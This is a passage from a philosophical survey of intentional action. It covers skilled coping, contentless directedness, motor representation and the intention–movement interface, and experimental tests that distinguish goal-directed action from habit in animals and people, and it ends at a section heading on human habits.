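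Searle argues that otherwise we could not tell moving an arm from having it moved by an electrode in the brain. The arm goes up in both cases, and he thinks that only the experience of one's own intention causing the movement can distinguish them. Dreyfus replies that there is a third kind of case. The tennis player does not experience an intention causing her arm to move, but she isn't compelled either. She lets the situation draw the movement out of her, and she could stop if she wanted to.

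This seems a fair description of what playing well is like, but the last condition partly supports Searle. If the swing is hers partly because she could stop it at will, then her will matters even when she isn't using it, as it does for Frankfurt's driver who coasts downhill. The two sides may also be talking about different goals. The player couldn't say what angle her racket should end up at, but she could easily say that she was trying to return the ball, and that may be all Searle needs.

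Dreyfus's own examples also make it doubtful that absorbed people lack beliefs. He applies his account to chess grandmasters, who can play a move every five to ten seconds without playing noticeably worse. They can't be comparing many alternatives in that time. But a grandmaster surely has a belief about where the opponent's queen is, and would give the queen's position as a reason for the move if asked. So a lack of deliberation isn't good evidence that someone has no belief.

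Experience can't tell us whether the brain represents a goal that the player isn't aware of, so Dreyfus appeals to a theory by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. On this theory, learning shapes a kind of landscape in the brain, with peaks and valleys, and brain activity tends to move towards the nearest valley floor, as a ball rolls downhill. The movements it produces on the way bring the body closer to a good grip on its situation. The landscape determines which way is down at each moment, so the player needn't represent where the bottom is. Dreyfus admits that one could call such a valley a representation in a very weak sense, because it incorporates past experience and leads to action.

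### Directedness with and without content

Suppose that the plain reach is aimed at the cup without any help from belief. One-level theorists still disagree about whether it has content.

One view is that the reach has content, but the content is not made of concepts. Kelly doesn't use the label "non-conceptual content", but he gives an argument for this view. Someone who believes that a slot is at 45 degrees must have a concept of that angle, which they could also use to think about a picture frame or a roof. D.F. seems to have no such concept. She cannot draw the slope of the slot, and she can turn her hand to match it only while moving the hand towards it. If her posting has content, it must be of a different kind.

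Kelly goes further. We can normally separate what someone thinks from their attitude to it, since one person may believe that the sun will shine while another only hopes so. He argues that we can't do this with D.F.'s posting. She learned to start posting a card, stop at the last moment and report the angle of her hand. But Kelly suspects that if someone then turned the slot, she would keep reporting the angle of her hand, so her report would not express what had guided the posting. Even if this conjecture is correct, it seems to show only that she couldn't believe or doubt the content of the state that guided her. That state might still have content that she could use only to guide the posting.

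Hutto (2013, *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*) defends the other view, that basic directedness has no content at all. He discusses a dog that chases a cat up a tree and goes on barking after the cat has slipped away. The dog might have behaved the same way if it had chased a squirrel, and nothing it does seems to settle whether it is thinking of a cat, a squirrel or just something to chase. Although we want to say that the dog believes the cat is up there, Hutto concludes that it is directed at a situation without representing that situation as being any particular way.

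Philosophers usually appeal to evolution to give the dog's state a definite content, but Hutto thinks this fails. Suppose that nearly every small dark thing that flew past the ancestors of today's frogs was a fly. Evolution would then have favoured snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things equally. We can learn from evolutionary history what an animal's responses target, but not under which description the animal represents the target, if it represents it at all. Hutto accepts that the responses are directed at targets but denies that this requires content. He and Glenda Satne later called this contentless directedness "ur-intentionality".

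Hutto counts these directed states as beliefs, although they cannot be true or false. So in his sense of the word, the plain reach might involve a belief. But it would not be the kind of belief Davidson's theory requires, because it could not serve as a premise showing that the action is desirable.

### Is this behaviourism again?

Some critics think that ur-intentionality repeats the mistake of behaviourism, which tried to explain what animals do by their histories of stimuli and responses. Behaviourism failed, they argue, because the stimuli an animal receives at any moment are too limited to explain its varied and specific behaviour. In their view, an animal that singles out one object and deals with it flexibly must have inner states that represent the object. They add that natural selection explains why some animals can dodge predators, but not how a particular animal dodges a predator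 at a given moment.

Hutto says that habit, imagination and individual learning can extend an animal's responses to natural signs, so his account isn't limited to fixed reactions. But someone who imagines a cup that isn't there seems to be representing it, so Hutto needs to explain how imagination can occur without content.

Dreyfus has a better reply, which he gives to the related complaint that artificial neural networks only associate inputs with outputs. In more sophisticated networks, the output depends on both the input and the network's current state, which earlier inputs have produced, so the same stimulus can lead to different responses. This meets the objection that stimuli are too meagre, because the stimulus alone no longer has to explain the response.

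*The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2015) also holds that there is directedness without content, but it replaces ur-intentionality with skilled responsiveness to "affordances", the possibilities for action that an environment offers to a creature with the right abilities. A girl who can't yet ride a bicycle may know that people ride them. Once she has learned, the pedals and handlebars prompt her movements. She also senses when she is losing her balance and corrects it, so her riding can go better or worse, even though nothing she does is true or false.

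This gives a contentless view a way to distinguish actions, which can go wrong, from mere reactions, which can't. But Kiverstein and Rietveld apply the same notion to a tick, which drops from its branch when it smells butyric acid, runs about on the mammal below until it feels warm skin, and then burrows in. That seems very much like a chain of stimuli and responses. If one notion covers both the tick and the cyclist, it doesn't explain why the cyclist is so much more flexible.

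The charge of behaviourism doesn't succeed as it stands, because defenders of contentless directedness can accept inner states that change with experience. But they then need a reason to deny that these states are representations.

### When does a state represent what it brings about?

Directive states shape what a system does, as opposed to carrying information about the world. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes that such a state is a representation if and only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours and makes a specific contribution to that outcome. A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. Brain activity that keeps a person balanced helps them throw a ball, but it doesn't represent throwing, because it contributes to almost everything they do.

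Ward argues that we should call something a representation only if doing so helps explain what happens. If a state always leads to the same behaviour, we need only say that it causes the behaviour. A nerve cell in the spinal cord that makes a muscle contract can do so in only one way, so it is merely a trigger. But if a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, which prepares movements, leads to grasping from any starting position and with whichever fingers are free, we learn something by saying that it represents grasping.

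Ward's test distinguishes the woman's reach from her knee jerk without mentioning belief. The tap below the knee triggers the same movement regardless of what it achieves. In the plain reach, her hand would follow the cup if someone nudged it, and she would use other fingers if her usual ones were hurt. If a single state is responsible for this flexibility, it represents her having the cup in her hand. This is true even if nobody ever moves the cup, because Ward requires only that the state could work in different ways.

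But flexible behaviour does not show that there is such a state. Ward rejects a rival account partly because it would attribute representations to a bacterium just because its movements serve several purposes, however simple its internal workings. A soap bubble becomes a sphere from many starting shapes, though no separate state in it brings this about. We would have to examine the woman's nervous system to find out whether she is more like the monkey or the bubble, so the disagreement between the two one-level views is partly a question for neuroscience.

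The experiments on D.F. somewhat favour the view that directedness involves content. In the version with the hidden object, her hand opened to suit the width of the object in the mirror, even on the many trials where the object she touched had a different width. Her grip seems to have been guided by a state that can be wrong, although a defender of contentless directedness could call it a response to a misleading sign. Freeman's valleys might also pass Ward's test, if one valley can lead the player to the same good grip through different movements. Dreyfus's "very weak sense" of representation would then be the ordinary sense for states that guide action.

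Ward acknowledges that almost everything passes the test if we count behaviours finely enough. For example, we could count a heart pumping blood at 80 beats a minute and at 90 as two behaviours. Ward suggests that the purposes of an explanation may settle which differences matter, or that two behaviours count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. On the first suggestion, whether the woman's reach involves a representation might depend on who is asking. The second avoids this, but Ward hasn't worked it out in detail. The reach seems a fairly safe case on either suggestion, because using a different finger is a larger change than beating a little faster.

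A state does not become a belief by passing Ward's test. It would direct action, as an intention does, rather than represent how things are. Ordinary intentions pass the test too. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. So the woman could have one state that represents the grasp and another that represents the tea she means to give. Scientists who study movement usually use the term "motor representation" only for the first.

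### Unconscious beliefs and wider plans

Davidson's followers can reply that they never claimed people consciously think about what they are doing. The woman may have an unconscious belief about where her cup is, just as the man who goes for a haircut has one about barbers. She would say it was on the table if asked, and she would stop reaching if she learned it was empty. This is a good answer to Dreyfus, whose evidence is mostly about what skilled people notice.

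It is less convincing about the fine detail of movement. We usually expect people to be able to use a belief for more than one purpose, such as answering a question or planning for later. D.F. couldn't use the information that guided her posting to describe the slot or match its angle, and she lost the information that guided her grip within two seconds. A theorist could still call these states beliefs, but then the word would cover any information that affects what someone does, and the claim that intentional action requires belief would rule out very little.

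Another reply is that skills usually serve wider plans. The tennis player decided to play, and she wants to win. The woman who reaches so easily for the cup does so because she wants a drink or wants to calm her guest, and without some such aim it would be hard to say why she reached for it at all. D.F.'s difficulties support this reply. According to *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, she could pick up objects skilfully but was poor at choosing the part to hold in order to use them. To drive in a nail, a person has to hold the hammer by the handle, and so must recognise which part is the handle. The right grip therefore depends on the agent's purpose and knowledge of the object, and motor intentionality doesn't seem to supply either.

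But it doesn't follow that the plan alone directs the grip. D.F.'s hand still closes neatly on the hammer when she takes it by the wrong end. Her purpose explains why she picked up a hammer, but not how her fingers came to fit it.

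## How do intentions connect with the control of movement?

Butterfill distinguishes purposive actions done with awareness of reasons from those done without it, and this distinction can apply within a single action. In one of his examples, Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what she is trying to do but can't say why a kiss should console him. Then she works it out and carries on kissing him, now partly because she sees the reason for it. On Butterfill's view, she has gone from one kind of purposive action to the other, although her purpose is the same.

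He argues that neither the Mentalists nor the Teleologists can explain every purposive action, and he gives a counterexample to each. Against the Mentalists, he cites rats that press a lever for sugar solution. He argues that learned associations can't explain the pressing, so it is purposive, but rats probably never think of anything as a reason. Against the Teleologists, he describes Tom, who recklessly overtakes another car to impress Ayesha even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. A Teleologist could say that the overtaking has a purpose because showing off has often impressed people. But we would still need to mention what Tom thinks to explain why he was irrational and not just mistaken.

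Butterfill seems right about these cases, but he sorts whole actions into kinds, and the woman's reach to calm her guest doesn't fit neatly into either. She may be fully aware of her reason for offering tea but have no idea why she turned her wrist as she did. It seems better to say that two kinds of state guide the same action, as Butterfill later argued with Corrado Sinigaglia.

### What motor representations represent

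In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue that some motor representations specify outcomes, such as grasping, tearing or throwing, and not only joint angles and muscle contractions. If so, the movement-control system is not just part of the machinery of action, much like muscles and bones, as philosophers have often assumed.

Researchers test this by changing the movement while keeping the outcome the same, or the reverse. Ordinary pliers grasp an object when the hand closes, but reverse pliers grasp it when the hand opens, so the same outcome requires opposite movements. A hand can also make the same grasping movement whether or not there is anything to grasp, and it can pick something up to eat it or to put it somewhere else. In each kind of experiment, some activity in the motor system varies with the outcome rather than the movement.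 Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, describes nerve cells in the premotor cortex that respond to outcomes at different levels of generality. Some fire only for one type of grip, some for any grasp with the hand, and some for a grasp with either the hand or the mouth.

Such correlations don't show that the motor system represents outcomes, because a state can carry information about an outcome without representing it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia therefore ask whether this information guides what the motor system does. They think representing outcomes would help with planning, since the best grip on a heavy frying pan depends on whether one is going to carry the food or tip it out. It would also help with monitoring, in which the motor system predicts the effects of a movement and adjusts it when the senses register something different. Predicting every joint separately would take a lot of computation,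 because the human hand alone can move in more than 20 independent ways. The usefulness of representing outcomes doesn't quite prove that motor systems do it, but the recordings make it a reasonable conclusion.

On the standard causal theory, an intention gives an action its purpose because it represents an outcome and causes the action in a way that normally brings that outcome about. Motor representations of outcomes do this too, so Butterfill and Sinigaglia conclude that these representations can direct an action at an outcome independently of intention. The plain reach could then be aimed at grasping the cup even if the woman had not formed an intention to grasp it. A two-level theorist can accept this, just as they can accept that Frankfurt's spider moves with a purpose, but can no longer say that a reach gets its aim only from beliefs and desires.

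### The interface problem

If motor representations were just very detailed intentions, we would have nothing more to explain. Butterfill and Sinigaglia deny that they are, because they think the two differ in format. A line on a map and a list of written directions can represent the same route, and so have the same content, in different formats. It is easier to read compass bearings off the map and easier to get a list of landmarks from the directions. We can therefore learn something about a mental state's format from what people find easy or hard to do with it.

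Most of the evidence about motor representations comes from studies of imagination. The time people take to imagine moving an object is closely related to the time they would take to move it, and imagining grasping a cup takes more effort when the handle is at an awkward angle. People judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand make more mistakes when the position would be hard for a real hand to reach. They show no such effect when making similar judgements about rotated letters. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, do not show this difference between hands and letters, although they see the same pictures. This suggests that healthy people use representations in a distinctively motor format to judge the hands.

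Intentions seem to have a different format. Someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in the next 48 hours without having decided which ones, and can reason from this intention to a plan. Butterfill and Sinigaglia conclude from this that intentions have a propositional format, like that of sentences, but the example shows only that some intentions do.

Suppose the woman has decided to offer tea rather than a blanket, and the cup stands next to a milk jug. She intends to pick up the cup, and motor representations guide her hand towards its handle. If they had specified grasping the jug, she would have picked that up instead. Her intention and the motor representations don't have to specify the same outcome, since she may have no intention about the handle. Butterfill and Sinigaglia say that outcomes match if one would normally cause or constitute the other, at least in part. Grasping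 the handle is part of picking up the cup, so those outcomes match, but grasping the jug isn't.

The interface problem is to explain how such matches come about, other than by accident, when the two states have different formats. What the woman sees can't fully explain what she intends, since she could have seen the same cup and decided to fetch a blanket. So it isn't enough to say that the sight of the cup triggers both states. A more natural idea is that her intention causes the corresponding motor representation, but then something has to establish which motor representation corresponds. Similarly, if you hear directions to the station and have to say whether a line on a map shows the same route, you need to translate one into the other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia complain that nobody knows how the brain might translate an intention into a motor representation, or even how to find out.

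Skilled typists can carry out an intention without knowing the details of the movements involved. They can easily intend to type "cup", and the correct fingers move, but they can't say which hand will type which letters. Shepherd describes an experiment in which typists who averaged 68 words a minute had to type only the letters of a word that one hand normally types. They became much slower and less accurate because they didn't know which letters those were.

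### Deferring to a motor representation

Butterfill and Sinigaglia look for a solution that doesn't require translation. If you say "Follow this route!" and point at a line on a map, you pick out a route without describing it in words. Your instruction defers to the map to settle which route it is about. They suggest that some intentions defer to motor representations in the same way. A surgeon might imagine several ways of grasping something delicate with tweezers, find a good one and think "Do that!". The thought is about a way of grasping, and a motor representation involved in the imagining determines which one.

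People don't have to imagine an action each time they intend it. Once the woman has a concept of grasping from her experience of grasping things, she can reuse it. Even if she has never seen this particular cup, her intention could defer to a motor representation of it, because seeing a mug sometimes involves representing the shape and orientation of its handle in motor terms.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, object that this proposal assumes the translation it was meant to avoid. You have to know which line on the map is the right one before you can usefully point at it, and an intention likewise has to defer to the right motor representation. This objection may not apply to the surgeon, because he finds the movement first and forms the intention afterwards. But the woman decides to pick up the cup before she reaches for it, so we still need to know how she gets from her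 intention to a matching motor representation.

If deferral works, the two levels are real, because no single planning process could use states in both formats. But they aren't independent, since a motor representation helps determine what the woman intends. Butterfill and Sinigaglia speculate that intending to act in the world may depend on having had experiences of acting. This would be awkward for a two-level theorist who thinks movements get their aims from intentions, because intentions would also get some of their content from the control of movement.

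### Pacherie's three layers

Elisabeth Pacherie's model has more than one layer of intention. In *The content of intentions*, Pacherie (2000) starts from Searle's distinction between a prior intention, which someone forms before acting, and an intention in action. In Searle's example, someone thinking about a philosophical problem suddenly gets up and paces about the room, with an intention in action but no prior intention to pace. Pacherie thought Searle had left it unclear how the two kinds of intention are connected, and looked to the neuroscience of movement for an answer.

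Her later model, which Mylopoulos and Pacherie defend, has three layers. A distal intention sets a goal and has to fit the agent's other plans and beliefs. A proximal intention ties the plan to the situation the agent now perceives. A motor intention specifies the movement in detail and adjusts it largely automatically. The woman has a distal intention to calm her guest with tea, a proximal intention to pick up this cup now, and a motor intention to grip the handle in a certain way.

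All three go on working during the reach. If the guest says she hates tea, the woman gives up the plan. If someone puts a vase in the way, she reaches round it. If the cup slides a little, her hand follows it, perhaps before she has noticed. Umberto Castiello and colleagues found something like this when they moved a target while people were reaching for it. People corrected their reach easily, but they didn't realise the target had moved until almost half a second later.

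Pacherie also uses the model to explain what goes wrong in cases like that of the nervous climber. John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but he is so overcome with emotion that he feels weak and sinks to his knees. His intention caused the right movement, but not by way of a motor intention. The same explanation may cover many cases of this kind, which would tell us a good part of what it means for an intention to cause a movement "in the right way". The explanation is probably incomplete, since the interfering neuroscientist could also produce the right motor intention.

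Mylopoulos and Pacherie connect the proximal and motor layers through executable concepts and motor schemas. A figure skating fan may have a concept of a triple salchow, a kind of jump, from watching other people do it, but only someone who can do the jump has an executable concept of it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie think we learn executable concepts together with motor schemas, which are stored patterns for types of action with some details left open. The schema for reaching might leave open the distance to the target, the speed of approach and the angle of the elbow. When someone uses an executable concept in a proximal intention, it activates the schema, and perception and attention help supply the missing values.

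On this account her intention influences her grip without fixing it, which seems right. There is also evidence that knowledge can affect grip directly. McIntosh and Lashley took two familiar British brands of matchbox, one 25% larger than the other, and made a replica of the larger brand in the smaller size. People opened their hands wider for this replica than for a normal box of the same size. They could see its actual size, but they also knew the brand's usual size.

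Shepherd thinks this only moves the problem. Action concepts presumably have a propositional format, since people reason with them, while motor schemas presumably have a motor format, since they are abstracted from motor representations. We still need to know how the two are linked. Mylopoulos and Pacherie answer that we learn the links by practice. That may be enough for familiar actions, since a driver can learn to brake at a red light without translating between formats. It is less clear how links learned by practice would let someone understand an instruction and do something quite new.

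### Which of these states are intentions?

Brozzo objects to calling everything in Pacherie's lowest layer a "motor intention". She thinks a genuine intention must be accessible to consciousness, must be able to combine with the agent's beliefs in reasoning, and must be irrational to hold if it conflicts with the agent's other intentions and beliefs. Some of Pacherie's motor intentions fail these tests. Brozzo keeps the name for intentions that pass them and represent an action in as much detail as some motor representation does.

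Blomberg and Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions and Non-Observational Knowledge of Action*, apply this to an expert chef who makes omelettes on autopilot. The chef doesn't deliberate about each stroke of the knife but can know about the strokes without watching. Blomberg and Brozzo argue that the chef has many intentions at once, some as general as making an omelette and some as specific as a downward stroke. But they don't think people intend every detail of a movement. In an experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod, people used a stylus to draw a line towards a target. They knew they were reaching for the target but didn't know the exact path of their hand. On Blomberg and Brozzo's view, the participants had a motor representation of the path but no intention to follow it.

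Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that this may be a dispute about terminology. They accept that we have only partial access to motor intentions, but point out that higher intentions constrain them and that the agent normally detects and reduces any mismatch during the action. So an agent's motor intentions will usually be consistent with the rest of their plans, even though this consistency doesn't come from reasoning.

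They are probably right about the word, and the number three seems to be partly a matter of choice too. Someone who intends to go to a conference also intends to book a room and pay the fee, and all of these are distal intentions. Motor goals contain other motor goals in the same way, so we could count five layers or ten. But however we count them, people can report and reason about some of these states and not others, and experiments like the one with the stylus can help to find where this changes.

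### Intentions in two formats

Shepherd doubts that intentions are only propositional. He relies on experiments in which people reach for a target on a screen without seeing their hand. A cursor shows the hand's movement, but the experimenters rotate the cursor's path by, for example, 45 degrees, and people gradually adapt. In a study by Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer, the experimenters told participants about the rotation after a few attempts and gave them marks beside the target to aim at. The participants hit the target immediately, but then their reaches began to drift away from it. Although they knew their strategy was working, their motor systems kept correcting for the gap between where they aimed and where the cursor went.

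Mazzoni and Krakauer used 80 trials. When Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry ran 320, participants learned to counteract the drift and had almost eliminated their errors by the end. Shepherd takes this as evidence against deferral, since the participants were overriding their motor representations and not deferring to them. This doesn't seem to follow, because a person could defer to a motor representation to say where to aim and still change the aim after a miss.

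A study by Kevin Day and colleagues matters more to Shepherd's proposal. Participants said where they were aiming before each reach. Adaptation was greatest around the place where a person most often aimed, and weaker further away. So the conscious intention seems to set the point around which the motor system learns. Shepherd concludes that the intention must specify this point in a format the motor system can use. On his view, a single intention can have both propositional content, which lets the agent reason with it, and motor content, which guides the movement.

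He adds that the first intentions children form may not be propositional. Children of 14 months pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped and hand it back, so they have some understanding of means and ends before they can reason in sentences. Perhaps their plans are about movements and goals, and they learn to put those plans into words later.

Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the experiments show that intentions and the motor system cooperate closely, which two separate states could also do. They point out that Shepherd allows for this in familiar actions. Someone who has often grasped the same mug may need only the thought of grasping it, because practice has linked the thought to a motor schema. If a learned link is enough there, it might also be enough in the experiments.

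Shepherd may also seem to have moved the interface problem inside the intention, where the two formats still have to agree. He replies that people combine formats all the time, for instance when they reason about a map, so everyone who studies the mind faces this version of the problem. This fairly answers the complaint that translation is uniquely mysterious in the case of action, but it doesn't explain how people combine the formats.

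If Shepherd is right, the woman's reach might involve one intention with two formats, where Butterfill and Sinigaglia find two states. The choice between these descriptions looks rather like a matter of terminology, but the difference behind the drift does not. People change their aim when they miss the target, whereas the motor system adapts when the cursor isn't where it predicted, even if the cursor is on the target. These two processes have different standards of success, and they would still be distinct if we gave all the states involved the same name.

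### Denying the problem

One could go further and deny that there is an interface problem in Butterfill and Sinigaglia's sense. The problem arises only if intentions and motor representations are in different formats and translation between them is a mystery. Both assumptions are open to question. People often decide how to do something by imagining how it would look and feel, and the resulting plan can be consistent with their beliefs without being in words. Translation between formats is also common, as when people describe a route from a map, even if we don't know exactly how it works.

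The experiments with the rotated cursor suggest that the motor system works towards the goal a person has chosen as a means, rather than their final goal. People aimed beside the target in order to hit it, and their motor systems adapted around the place where they aimed. In the woman's case, the motor system would work towards picking up the cup rather than calming the guest.

On this view the number of levels is mostly unimportant, because what counts as a means depends on the plan. The woman takes the handle in order to pick up the cup, and picks up the cup in order to give the guest tea, so picking up the cup is both a goal and a means. A surgeon may plan a grasp in several stages that the woman never thinks about, and so have more levels of intention for much the same movement. However many levels there are, they end where the agent stops choosing how to do things and the motor system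 settles the remaining details.

Ellen Fridland and Shepherd disagree about how intelligent the motor system is below that point. Shepherd discusses a study by Dan Liu and Emanuel Todorov, who moved a target late in a reach and found that people fell short of it even when they had time to correct. Fridland takes the study to show that the motor system leaves errors alone when they don't matter to the task, and concludes that motor control is intelligent "all the way down". Shepherd replies that these errors did matter, since people missed the target. They were trading accuracy for a steady hand at the end of the movement, and people who had not been told to stop at the target were more accurate. The motor system handled the trade-off, but what people were trying to do affected how it did so.

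## How do experiments tell goal-directed action from habit in animals and people?

The people who reached for a target with a rotated cursor could say where they were aiming. Animals can't, and some philosophers doubt that animals do anything on purpose. Davidson is committed to this doubt because he thought only creatures with language have beliefs. To see whether he was right, we will look at his argument and then at the experiments psychologists use to test whether an animal acts because of what it expects and wants.

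### Does belief require language?

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson argues that propositional attitudes, such as believing, hoping or wanting that something is the case, come only as a set. A dog that believed a cat was up a tree would also need some beliefs about what cats and trees are. According to Steward's *Animal Agency* (2022), Stephen Stich doubted that dogs have beliefs because we can't say exactly what they would believe, as with Hutto's barking dog.

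This doesn't show that belief requires language, since an animal might have a small set of beliefs about the few things that matter to it. Davidson therefore adds that a creature has beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be true or false. He thinks a creature could get this idea of objective truth only by communicating with others in a language. If so, animals without language have no beliefs, and no other propositional attitudes either.

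The claim that a believer must understand what a belief is seems the most doubtful. A dog that finds no cat up one tree and tries another appears to have changed its mind, and it's hard to see why it would also have to think "my belief was false". A creature may need the concept of belief to examine or justify its beliefs, but not to have them. One could also accept that belief needs something like a language and still attribute beliefs to animals. Starzak and Newen point out in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that followers of Jerry Fodor do this, because they believe thinking takes place in an inner language.

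### Reasons without general concepts

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley accepts for the sake of argument that animals lack concepts in the full sense. A person who has a concept can reuse the parts of a thought in any context. For example, someone who can infer from Ann outranking Bob and Bob outranking Carol that Ann outranks Carol can apply the same reasoning to three trees with different amounts of fruit. A monkey might manage this with the ranks of other monkeys but not with trees. Hurley argues that the monkey could still act for reasons of its own, but those reasons would be tied to one kind of situation.

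Her main example is a chimpanzee called Sheba, whom the psychologist Sarah Boysen offered two dishes of sweets. Whichever dish Sheba pointed at went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the other one. She kept pointing at the fuller dish, and so kept getting fewer sweets. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to read, and Sheba immediately began to point at the smaller number. When Boysen put sweets back in the dishes, Sheba went back to pointing at the fuller one.

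One explanation is that Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself pointing at a pile of sweets. If so, sweets should be especially tempting beside a numeral. Boysen later tested five chimpanzees on pairs of a numeral and some real sweets, and three of them did as well as with two numerals. Hurley thinks this supports her view that the numerals made a reason available that the sweets did not. The evidence is weak, since the other two chimpanzees chose at chance, but she needs to show only that her explanation is possible.

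Hurley holds that an agent with reasons must be able to combine the same end with different means, and the same means with different ends, and must also be able to make mistakes. A thermostat meets the first requirement in a simple way, because it heats or cools depending on the temperature. But nothing about the thermostat determines whether it has failed to reach one target or is successfully pursuing another. Hurley thinks an animal can make real mistakes because its control of its behaviour is much more complex and because evolution has given that behaviour functions. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but adds that philosophers also find it hard to say what makes it true that a person has broken one rule rather than followed another.

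Steward thinks that if a theory of action implies that animals don't act, we should doubt the theory. She starts with Frankfurt's spider, which moves its own legs when it walks but not when a child moves them with strings. We can tell these cases apart without knowing whether the spider has beliefs. She also counts as actions some things that people neither intend nor particularly want to do, such as fiddling absent-mindedly with their jewellery.

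She doesn't count everything that moves as an agent. The paramecium, a single-celled creature, swims in a direction that depends on a few factors, such as the water's temperature and acidity. If those factors completely fix its movements, the paramecium has nothing left to settle. But a cow wandering across a field may make movements that didn't have to happen just then or in just that way. This condition would be very hard to test because we would need to know whether the cow could have moved differently with everything else held fixed. It also doesn't tell us what the cow is trying to achieve.

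### The belief criterion and the desire criterion

Bennett (1991) explains in *How to read minds in behavior* that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and the other way round. A rat pressing a lever might want food and think that the lever provides it, or it might want to hear a click. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed testing belief and desire separately. On their view, an animal's action is intentional only if it depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. An intentional action should therefore change if the experimenter changes either what the action causes or how much the animal wants the result.

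Many actions that look purposeful fail tests of whether they are goal-directed. Hungry animals, for example, keep approaching a place where food usually arrives even if approaching makes the food disappear. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) describe a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food and pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials.

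Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that such animals might believe that pecking brings food, and that an occasional meal is enough to sustain this belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the meals came when the pigeon was not pecking, and that these meals made it start again. If the pigeon had been acting on a belief about what pecking causes, the meals should have discouraged pecking.

### Outcome devaluation

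Psychologists test the desire criterion by making the outcome less attractive. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters either let the rat eat pellets until it has had enough or give it an injection that makes it feel sick after eating them.
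3. The rat returns to the lever. It can press as much as it likes, but no pellets arrive.

The last step matters because, if pellets still arrived, the rat could learn from each press that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, it can only use what it already knows, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are no longer good. It has never received a devalued pellet for pressing. After moderate training, rats press less if the pellets have been devalued than if they still like them.

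Using sickness complicates these experiments. Hurley reports that rats that have become sick after eating sugar immediately become less likely to approach the place where it arrives, but they keep pressing the lever for it unless they have tasted the sugar again between the sickness and the test. Similarly, rats that learned to press for sugar water when hungry don't adjust their pressing when thirsty unless they have already drunk it when thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson mention this case to show that an experimenter could easily conclude, wrongly, that an action was not intentional.

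### Contingency degradation

To test the belief criterion, experimenters change what the action causes. Rats press a lever less when pressing no longer helps them get food, but they keep approaching the place where the food arrives.

We can measure how much an action contributes to an outcome by subtracting the outcome's probability without the action from its probability with it. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) first rewarded people with probability 0.6 in each second in which they pressed a key and never when they didn't, a difference of 0.6. They then kept the same probability for presses but rewarded people with probability 0.9 in each second in which they did nothing, so the difference fell to −0.3. People who kept pressing could then expect to earn less money than if they had done nothing.

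### Model-free and model-based learning

These two tests correspond roughly to a distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn from rewards. A model-free learner stores a single number for each action, based on how much reward that action has brought in the past. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and, separately, how good each outcome is, and uses both to work out an action's value when it has to choose.

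Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets, which are worth 10 to it, or pull a chain for sugar water, which is worth 4. After training, a model-free rat has stored a value of 10 for pressing the lever and 4 for pulling the chain. Either kind of rat then gets sick after eating pellets in its home cage, so a pellet is now worth −5 to it. A model-based rat knows that the lever leads to pellets, so it works out that pressing is worth −5 and pulls the chain the first time it has a choice. The model-free rat hasn't pressed the lever since it got sick, so its stored value for pressing is still 10 and it presses the lever.

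It could learn better by trying. Suppose that after each press it moves its stored number a fifth of the way towards what it has just received:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

After three nasty pellets, a model-free rat's stored number for the lever would have fallen from 10 to 7, then 4.6, then 2.7, and the rat would switch to the chain. In a test without pellets, the reward is 0, so the number falls from 10 to 8, then 6.4, and so on. It would fall in the same way for a model-free rat that still liked pellets. So if rats with devalued pellets press less than other rats from the beginning of the test, a stored number for each action can't explain the difference.

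Contingency degradation is less decisive in this respect when rewards keep coming, as they did for Molinero's participants. A model-free learner that stored a number for waiting as well as for pressing would start with 0 for waiting. Using the same rule, it would value waiting above pressing after about five seconds of doing nothing, without knowing what causes what. So given enough time, someone could pass this test by learning only which option brings more reward.

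### Habits in rats

Adams found that devaluation no longer has an effect after long training. Rats that had pressed the lever many more times kept pressing it even though they no longer wanted the pellets. Psychologists call this a habit and usually explain it by a link between seeing the lever and pressing it that grows stronger with each reward. In Butterfill's terms, it would be response behaviour, which associations can explain, rather than purposive action.

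Long training doesn't always make rats insensitive to devaluation. Rats stayed sensitive in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985), and so do rats that can choose between two responses during training. Even when rats do become insensitive, repetition may not be the reason. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever for pellets while hungry, and some then ate the pellets while full. After moderate training, this experience made them press less when full, but after long training it made no difference. A further experiment traced the change to how often the rats had eaten pellets while hungry, not to the additional pressing. When the overtrained rats ate more of the pellets while full, they did press less.

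This suggests that at least some overtrained rats were still pressing to get pellets. They had so much experience of pellets being good that a little contrary experience did not change their minds.

### Habits in people

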